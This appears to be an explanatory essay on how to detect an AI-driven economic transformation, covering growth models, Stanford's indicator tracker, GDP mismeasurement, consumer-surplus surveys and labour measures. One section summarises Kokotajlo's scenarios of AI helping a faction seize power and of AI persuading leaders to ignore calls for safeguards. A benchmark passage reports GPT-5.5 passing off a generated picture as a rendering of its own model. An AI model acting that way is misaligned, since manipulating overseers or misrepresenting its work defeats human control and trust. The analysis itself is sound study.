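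They also show that growth could pass 30% a year with no new inventions, provided that a machine worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. If the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, an equivalent machine costs about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices, and a saving rate of 20% is enough. If the brain performs ten times as many, the machine costs $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. The conclusion therefore depends on the brain's speed, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

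*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) weakens an earlier objection that growth of this kind requires capital to be a good substitute for labour throughout the economy. In its model, machines and people can complement each other at any moment, but machines learn to do more tasks as firms accumulate data. Data and capital together can produce runaway growth, though either alone produces only finite growth.

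Much of the newest work concerns a narrower loop, in which AI does AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) centres on a quantity, r, which is above 1 when research labour grows fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns. It cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. If r stayed there after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the condition that AI systems must become cheaper to run as well as more capable, because otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgment, computing power and data as inputs whose scarcity could stall the loop.

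Progress in AI is not growth in GDP, though. Chip factories, hospitals and building sites would still have to change before output did.

### The tasks that machines leave behind

The main counterargument is that most production requires many different tasks, so the slowest essential ones, which economists call weak links, limit output. A hospital with instant paperwork still needs nurses. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much weak links matter.

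Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a share s of GDP and do them with infinite productivity. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The next table shows the factor for software and for all the cognitive work that now accounts for about a third of GDP.

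| σ | Software, s = 2% | All cognitive work, s = 1/3 | Cognitive work, if the freed workers and capital move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 5.06 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, at which infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by less than 20%. But their calculation in effect leaves displaced workers idle, because it adds no workers to the remaining tasks. The last column multiplies their result by a further 1/(1 − s), which assumes that everything freed from cognitive work is equally useful elsewhere. That assumption is generous, since an accountant who loses their job can't immediately become a good electrician, so the truth probably lies between the last two columns.

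Erdil and Besiroglu make the generous assumption, which largely explains why their figures look so different. With σ at 0.5 and machines doing 90% of tasks at negligible cost, they find that output rises a hundredfold. Removing weak links multiplies output by ten, and moving all inputs to the remaining tasks multiplies it by ten again. But a hundredfold rise means average growth above 30% a year only if it takes less than about 17.5 years, and the fivefold rise in the table averages less than 18% a year over a decade.

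Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The inputs are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this minimum falls to 0.1 when they halve the rate of automation implied by these judgments.

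In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or 3% of tasks remain human forever. Growth later explodes in the first case and falls towards the slow rate at which people improve in the second. An observer could not tell from decades of ordinary growth figures which future was coming.

Other recent estimates of how much automation is enough vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the GATE model, growth can exceed 20% once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, and passes 30% when AI does roughly 50% to 70%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks faster growth requires machines to replace the vast majority of weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the last weak link may be humans checking AI's work. It also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate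 that AI will add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity over a decade.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single model's results depend on its assumptions. In the modest scenario, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. Its model leaves out robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity.

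Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They accept that a textbook model can produce such growth, but argue that it would require automation to spread quickly across the whole economy and reach research, people to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, firms to find buyers and invest, and cyberattacks to destroy little value.

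In a survey, economists asked to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030 predicted annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement over AI's abilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in their forecasts, so better tests of AI systems would do little to resolve the dispute. Better evidence on how easily tasks substitute for one another would help more, but the existing evidence is thin. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is at least 1, an infinite productivity gain on any one task would raise output without limit.

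### Nordhaus's six tests

Growth may respond late to advanced AI, but other economic figures might move earlier. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which growth rises rapidly because improvements in computing and AI keep leading to further improvements. He considered the key question to be how readily information can substitute for conventional inputs, and concluded that the singularity was not near. Futurism reported that two of the seven indicators in the 2015 version pointed towards a singularity. The 2021 version has six tests and reaches the same conclusion.

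In 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, built the Transformation Tracker, a regularly updated set of indicators based on this work. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains which of the six tests the lab kept.

| Nordhaus's test | Kept? | The lab's reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | No | Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
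| Productivity growth rises | Yes | |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | |
| Capital rises relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate | No | The ratio could move either way |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of capital | Yes | |
| More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts | No | Nobody regularly publishes suitable estimates, though the lab plans to |

The ratio of capital to output is ambiguous because it may rise at first, as firms build huge numbers of data centres before those centres produce much, and fall later, as each machine produces more and more. The lab also had good practical reasons for leaving out substitutability, but the omission is serious. Nordhaus thought the outcome depended on substitutability, and the economists above still disagree about it.

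### Stanford's twelve indicators

The lab added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and two measures of capital's role in supply chains. A supply-chain measure shows how much of a dollar spent on electronics, for example, eventually goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers, including those at every supplier. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human help. All twelve indicators cover the United States. These were the readings on 1 July 2026.

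| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital share in the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest supply-chain capital share in any sector | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
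| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its past range |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
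| Capital share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Software and R&D as a share of private business assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists six indicators as neutral, four as mild and two as strong, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The reading for May was seven neutral, three mild and two strong.

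The lab uses four steps to decide what counts as mild or strong, based on how unusual each figure would be if nothing had changed.

1. It arranges every indicator so that an increase points towards transformation. Shares cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it converts each share p into ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no such limits.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997. It lets the deviations from the trend persist from one period to the next, as booms and slumps do.
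3. It generates many artificial histories from this fit, refits the trend to each one, and simulates the years after 2019. It centres these simulations on the trend's level in 2010 and does not let them continue to rise or fall with the trend.
4. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and anything else is neutral.

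The third step matters most. For example, a share that stood at 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since would be 43.2% in 2026. Suppose it normally deviates from its centre by about 1.5 points. Measured against a flat centre of 40%, the 2026 value is at about the 98th percentile, which is strong evidence, but it is only at the 50th if the centre follows the old trend. The lab chose the flat centre deliberately, partly because it regards a trend's persistence as evidence. This choice is defensible for judging whether the economy is becoming more like one that runs on machines, but a high percentile measured this way does not show that AI has changed the direction of the trend.

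### What chance alone would produce

If nothing had changed, each of the twelve indicators would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile and a 5% chance of reaching the 95th, so on average 2.4 would reach the 80th and 0.6 would reach the 95th. In the July reading, six reached the 80th percentile, and two of those reached the 95th. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach the 80th percentile by chance only about 2% of the time, which looks impressive. Two or more would reach the 95th about 12% of the time, so that count looks unremarkable.

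But the indicators are far from independent. Output appears in all three growth and productivity measures, the two software measures share much of the same data, and electricity is part of energy consumption. Correlation leaves the average number of indicators that pass at 2.4 but makes extreme counts more common. If the twelve were six pairs, and both indicators in a pair always passed or failed together, six or more would pass about 10% of the time.

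Older trends weaken the comparison further. Both strong readings come from series that were already rising before modern AI systems existed, but the simulations hold those series flat after 2010. Without those two indicators, four of the remaining ten pass, when two would be expected. Even if the indicators were independent, four or more would pass about 12% of the time. The July reading is compatible with an early transformation, but also with a few long-running trends and no transformation.

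Productivity readings are the most direct evidence, but they are also disputed. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade, and that AI's benefits were beginning to arrive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that spending on data centres could explain much of the GDP growth behind this figure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effect on total productivity has so far been small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. The tracker run by Brynjolfsson's lab still classed labour productivity as neutral in July. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that one good year is well within its normal range.

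### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of the indicators record what has already happened. Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, also reflect what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders must offer more to attract savings. Firms that expect high returns from new machines will also pay more to borrow. In the simplest textbook model,

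real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per head

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 10% lifts the rate from 3% to 11%.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds that protect lenders against inflation. A ten-year yield averages expectations over the decade, which can hide a late jump in growth. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% for the last two years of the decade. The jump would raise average growth over the decade by 5.6 percentage points, so the expected increase is about 0.56 points, and with θ equal to 1 the yield rises by roughly the same amount. A change in government borrowing could easily move the yield that much, and so could the boom in data-centre construction,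 which competes for savings whether or not it ever pays off.

Very low real rates would be fairly good evidence that investors as a group do not expect explosive growth within ten years. The lab's mild reading in July is harder to interpret. Real yields fell for much of the period before 2019, so centring the simulations on 2010 makes the test stricter for interest rates, although it makes the test easier for the capital share. Rates have therefore risen meaningfully, but we cannot tell why from the yield alone. Fear of catastrophe could also push yields up, since people who doubt they will be alive in ten years have little reason to save.

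## Why GDP can miss a transformation

Growth thresholds rely on the assumption that if AI transformed the economy, real GDP would eventually grow much faster. This assumption could fail for three reasons. The formula for real GDP can give a low growth figure even while people are becoming much better off. Statisticians may lack the data to apply the formula properly to AI. And the most important change may happen before output responds.

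### How a new good can lower measured growth

Nobody can add tonnes of wheat to hours of music, so statisticians calculate the growth of real GDP as an average over all goods, weighted by spending:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and w₁ is its share of total spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity grows by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to overall growth.

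*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) gives a simple example of how this average can fall even when people are better off. An economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once concerts are established, their number grows by 1% a year. People are better off because they have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. But an extra meal is worth less and less to people who already eat well, while concerts stay scarce, so spending shifts from food to music. When music accounts for half of all spending, measured growth is 3%. When it accounts for 90%, growth is 1.4%, and in the long run growth falls towards 1%.

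The effect on the level of GDP compounds. Over fifty years, growth at 5% multiplies output by more than eleven, whereas growth at 1% raises it by only 64%. The world without music would therefore have a far larger real GDP, although everyone in it would be worse off. If people in the musical world later gave up concerts, their GDP would fall further. Both worlds would then have exactly the same food and nothing else, but the formerly musical one would have a much lower GDP. So real GDP depends on the path an economy took as well as on what it now produces.

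This problem would disappear if everyone had the same unchanging tastes and if rich and poor people divided their budgets among goods in the same proportions (homothetic preferences). Growth in real GDP would then match growth in a consistent measure of how well off people were. Real preferences are not like this. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

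Better surveys can't solve the problem either. They can estimate what people would pay for a good that is free or new, and Trammell accepts that a perfect survey would correct the usual undercounting of new goods, but that is a separate error. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025) gives an earlier example in which the new good first appears at a price just high enough that nobody buys it. A survey would find no uncounted benefit, yet GDP growth is still misleading. GDP grows at 2% a year until machines take over all production, then at 30% a year for 14 years as the extra output goes into the new good. After that, productivity in the old good doubles every year, but productivity in the new good stops rising. By then the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year. Without the new good, it would have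 grown by 100% a year.

Trammell's argument resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. But Trammell notes that Baumol's point concerns existing goods, whereas new goods could keep slowing measured growth even after machines did all the work. Jess Riedel replied that the result comes from how people value the goods and has little to do with novelty or automation. When Riedel rebuilt the example with both goods available from the start, growth still fell to the slower rate. On that view, AI should raise GDP much as earlier advances did, unless human preferences have some strange feature that would appear only at great wealth. Riedel therefore expects rapid growth. Trammell himself gives roughly even odds that growth will peak at more than ten times its present rate.

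### Where GDP still works, and what could replace it

GDP tracks prosperity closely in the comparisons people usually make. At any given time, a country with a higher GDP can buy more of the existing goods. Over a few years, GDP mostly rises and falls with employment. Over many decades, old goods become more plentiful while new ones appear, so output and living standards rise together. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, similarly defends GDP per head as a standardised measure of things people value.

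Trammell shows that these correlations would hold even in a world where every invention lowered growth. Suppose the first good grows by 5% a year, the second by half as much, the third by a third as much, and so on. An economy that invents n goods then grows by 5/n% a year. It grows by 5% if it stops at one good and by 1% if it invents five, but its people live better with five. Within either history, rich countries would have higher GDP than poor ones, and later decades higher GDP than earlier ones. We observe only one history, so the correlations can't show whether the faster-growing future is the better one. We also can't tell from forecasts of 30% and 3% growth which future AI would have changed more.

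An analyst can look for a transformation that GDP misses by examining the components of GDP growth. Headline growth would look ordinary, but quantities of familiar goods would be rising unusually fast and their prices collapsing. Spending would be shifting to goods that barely existed ten years earlier and whose quantities were growing slowly. This check is imperfect because published categories are broad, and a new product may be counted in an old category for years.

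Freezing the price weights at some earlier date does not help, because it overstates the importance of goods that have since become much cheaper. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that manufacturers now make almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, a year's production would be worth about 10²⁴ dollars, billions of times world output.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose a replacement based on how people trade money against the risk of death. If workers need $1,370 more a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a statistical life is $13.7 million, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. People who have more to live for should demand more, whether the reason is better medicine, new kinds of entertainment or greater freedom. The formula is

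growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

The last two terms adjust for changes in how much an extra dollar is worth to people. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, estimated growth in well-being is 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, or roughly a sevenfold rise. Conventional calculations give only about a doubling. But each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers estimated annual growth in well-being by one point. Trammell and Jones find that if the right rate were four points above the yield on short-term government debt, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Well-being is a better thing to measure than GDP, but nobody could yet use this method to detect a transformation.

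### What the national accounts leave out

Even with a perfect formula, statisticians would need data on how much people use AI, what they use it for and how fast it improves. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect official statistics to measure all three poorly.

Much of the use of AI is free. In May 2025, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% were paying for that service. National accounts measure household consumption mainly by spending, so they record almost nothing for the users who don't pay.

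Businesses do pay for AI, but mostly as an input. GDP counts only final products, since counting both the flour and the bread would count the flour twice. A drug company's spending on AI-assisted legal work is therefore counted only as part of the price of its drugs. Statisticians also publish tables of what industries buy from one another, but Coyle and Poquiz doubt that these would reveal a change in how people work. If such tables had existed when steam power arrived, they would have recorded more engines and more cotton but not the rise of the factory. An observer would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers to see that. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys typically don't record what AI firms buy or how much they spend on it.

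Changes in quality are even harder to measure. If a hospital makes more accurate diagnoses for the same money, statisticians who measure its output by cost will record no change. Recorded output can even fall while people become better off. Suppose a clinic charges $50 for each of 1,000 consultations, and a free chatbot then handles 400 of them equally well. The clinic's recorded output drops from $50,000 to $30,000, although patients receive the same care and keep $20,000. Total GDP recovers if they spend that money elsewhere, but this takes time.

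Statistical methods also change slowly. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts makes AI a distinct type of software, but agencies still have to redesign their surveys and classifications. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting data on tasks and time, such as how long it takes to produce a legal document or get a diagnosis. Those figures could change well before revenue does.

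GDP can also miss income for accounting reasons unrelated to quality or free services. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia designs chips and has other companies make them, which complicates the accounting. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028, enough to change how an analyst interprets the growth figures.

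Errors like these should leave recognisable signs, such as heavy use with little recorded spending, or revisions that raise growth estimates for past years. They should also shrink as agencies collect better data, but the problem with the string quartets would remain.

### How 140% growth becomes 2,000%

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the output that the standard national accounts obscure. They treat American AI as a single industry and adjust its 2025 output for quality.

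1. They start with the electricity that AI data centres use and work out how many hours each type of chip ran. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives spending on AI computing, which rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, or by 142%.
2. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the amount of computing grew faster than spending, by 214%.
3. They assume that half of this computing went to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and research.
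4. For inference, they track the lowest price of a given level of performance on standard tests. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by about 97% a year, which is a 35-fold drop. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell about 16-fold. Spending 2.4 times as much at a sixteenth of the price buys about 39 times the output.
5. For training, they combine the growth in computing with better algorithms, which made each unit of computing go nearly three times as far. Output rose almost ninefold.
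6. Inference therefore grew by 3,754% and training by 788%. Weighted equally, the average is 2,271%.

The equal weights come from the assumption in the third step, for which there is little evidence. If the two growth rates stayed the same, the total would be about 1,530% with a weight of one-quarter on inference and about 3,010% with a weight of three-quarters. All of these rates are extraordinary, but the precise figure means little. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) names algorithmic progress as the largest force behind the growth, ahead of new data centres and better chips.

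One way to measure AI's contribution to the economy is to imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory stands on an island that buys power and labour from the mainland. In 2025 the island produced $110 billion of model training, which counts as investment, and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion for the electricity and labour it bought leaves about $250 billion, close to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

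This hardly shows up in GDP because collapsing prices cancel most of the growth in quantity, so revenue only slightly more than doubles. The island's output grew by $148 billion in 2025. Even if the accounts captured all of that growth, it would be only about 0.5% of a $30 trillion economy. They capture it unevenly, because businesses buy much of the output as an input and the activity is spread over dozens of industry categories. If the quality gains passed in full into final products, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey offer this as an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasurement currently changes the headline figures much.

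One objection to Korinek and McKelvey's estimate is that it measures what AI could do, not what anyone gained from it. The quality adjustment rests entirely on test scores, but a company that can suddenly buy sixteen times as many correct answers for the same money may have a use for only a few more. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It* (2026), a review of the estimate, makes this argument and recommends publishing ranges that show how much the result depends on its assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey largely agree, conceding that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and that many people use powerful models for trivial tasks.

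This objection rules out the estimate as a measure of how far society has changed, because a 23-fold rise in capacity need not bring a 23-fold rise in benefit. Computing power was similarly a poor measure for Morris's index. The estimate may be more useful as a warning. Semiconductors and the internet made workers more productive, so their effect on GDP depended on what workers could do with them. If AI could replace workers across the economy, buyers would compare its price with wages rather than with the price of last year's model. Korinek and McKelvey expect that AI prices would then fall more slowly, or even rise, and that growth in capacity would raise GDP much more directly. An analyst could watch for AI prices levelling off while capacity kept growing, although a chip shortage might produce the same pattern.

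### Asking users what AI is worth

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, aims to add consumer surplus from new and free goods to GDP. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. The paper *GDP-B*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, sets out the method and applies it to products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The shares who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average monthly value per user. Multiplying that value by the number of users and by twelve gives the annual surplus.

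| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford web page that tracks the estimate, put the consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion by July 2026. It had grown since March because more people were using AI, while the average valuation had fallen slightly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that the surplus was $97 billion in 2024, when the main AI companies had only about $7 billion in American revenue.

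In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for less than $12, but the average was $124.50. The 12% who refused even $500 account for $60 of that average if each is counted as exactly $500. Nearly half of the measured surplus therefore comes from a small group whose true valuations are unknown, and the total depends heavily on where the researchers capped their offers, since a higher cap would raise it. On the other hand, nobody in the AI survey had to give anything up, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. The surplus also leaves out benefits to people other than the user and harms such as lost skills.

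GDP-B shows that AI is worth far more to consumers than they pay for it, but the gain is too small to amount to a hidden transformation. This surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, a little over 0.2% of American GDP. An error in that estimate would have to be very large to change that conclusion.

### A point of no return before growth

Even if every statistic were accurate, GDP growth might accelerate too late to be a useful sign. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance this point would come years before world output accelerated.

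He reasons that faster growth and a loss of control would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Suppose that AI able to speed up the whole economy appeared in 2030 and took six years to spread through factories, offices and shops, so that growth accelerated in 2036. If AI able to help a small group seize power appeared in 2032 and took one year to be used that way, the point of no return would come in 2033, before growth accelerated, even though the more economically useful system was invented first. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

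Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the political delay could be shorter. To automate ordinary jobs, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Companies need time to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI system with harmful goals might only have to persuade those in charge to ignore the people who wanted more safeguards. Governments in a new cold war could also keep their best systems off the market, so that even very capable AI did little for output. Persuasive AI could damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do.

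He also points to European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. In Kokotajlo's view, people elsewhere could by then do little to stop Europeans from dominating the world. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. An observer who waited for that acceleration would have noticed the change more than a century too late.

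This example is weaker if we look at the leading countries instead of the whole world. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output before industrialisation, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, but by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, so something had clearly changed there before 1700. Kokotajlo has accepted that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the history supports him less than he had thought. But even national figures would have missed Spain's conquest of much of the Americas, including Mexico and Peru, in this period. Spain's population growth barely changed, from 0.11% to 0.13% a year.

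Paul Christiano, whose doubling test Kokotajlo was criticising, expected growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo reports Christiano's argument that companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier products, and so speed up the economy in the months or years before much better systems arrived. Others object that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that noticeable acceleration might require machines to take over something like 30% of human tasks, which could easily include enough to make a point of no return possible. Matthew Barnett commented on the post that major technologies can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them.

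These arguments don't settle whether a point of no return would come before GDP growth accelerates. Christiano's reply depends on how quickly businesses can adopt AI, and Kokotajlo's depends on how easily a person or a machine could turn ability into power. Kokotajlo's scenarios show that the point of no return could come first, but we can't infer how likely that is from the number of scenarios he lists. He said that the arguments were not conclusive and that growth might accelerate at the same time or years earlier. In a later review of the post, he called it probable that the point of no return would come first, but he added no evidence to justify the change.

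Kokotajlo does show that ordinary growth is weak evidence that people still control what happens next, so the neutral growth readings in Stanford's tracker shouldn't reassure anyone on that point. If people lost control, growth data would show it only in hindsight, as an acceleration that began after the decisive events. In one of his scenarios, annual world growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. He considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better proxy, because investors can react before output changes. But share prices reflect expected profits, so they might not change if a government kept its most powerful system secret. An analyst would need direct measures of political and military power, such as who controls the strongest systems and who can overrule them.

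## Measuring who does the work and who receives the income

An economy can grow at an ordinary rate while coming to depend much less on human labour. Suppose output rises by 2% a year for twenty years, or about 49% in total, while the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages would fall by about half. Growth would look normal throughout, but most households would have lost much of their income, and workers would have lost bargaining power.

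What AI can do, whether it is used, how many people are employed, and who receives the savings are easy to confuse, and each needs its own measure. For example, AI may be able to translate an agency's manuals, but the agency may not use it because clients forbid it. If the agency does use AI, it may keep all ten of its translators and take on more work. If it dismisses five, the money it saves may go to its owners, or to its clients through lower prices.

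| Quantity | Main measure | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | Share of real freelance projects that AI completes acceptably | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Tasks people use AI for | Share of US businesses that report using AI | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Jobs lost | US payrolls, compared by age and exposure to AI | No widespread loss, but a 19% gap for young workers in exposed jobs, June 2026 |
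| Labour share of income | National accounts | Capital's share still on its long upward trend in the US, July 2026 |

### Freelance projects as a test of ability

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a human professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

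The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026. The next best models in the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page scored about 21%. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Some of the earlier part of this rise came from better test conditions. In the mid-2026 round, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, and half the projects had cost $200 or less when done by a person, so an agent could pass the test without doing the job much more cheaply.

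The automation rate counts projects regardless of their dollar value. The agent that scored 2.5% completed projects worth $1,720 of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2% by value. The test also leaves out physical work, teamwork, and jobs such as tutoring that involve dealing with a client. An agent that scored 100% might still be worse than people at much of the work they do from home.

Human grading is expensive, but the results depend on it. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models overstated the scores of two newer ones by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

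### Counting the firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million and asks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The bureau then widened it to any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use roughly doubled, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. An analyst who joined the two series would see a jump in adoption that came mostly from the change in wording.

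On the new wording, AI use rose from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to bureau data reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%. The question changed again on 19 October, as Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. To comply with an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence", which it explains is the new name for AI. Later readings may not be comparable with earlier ones.

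Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) gives a figure of 86%, but for small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, which are not typical.

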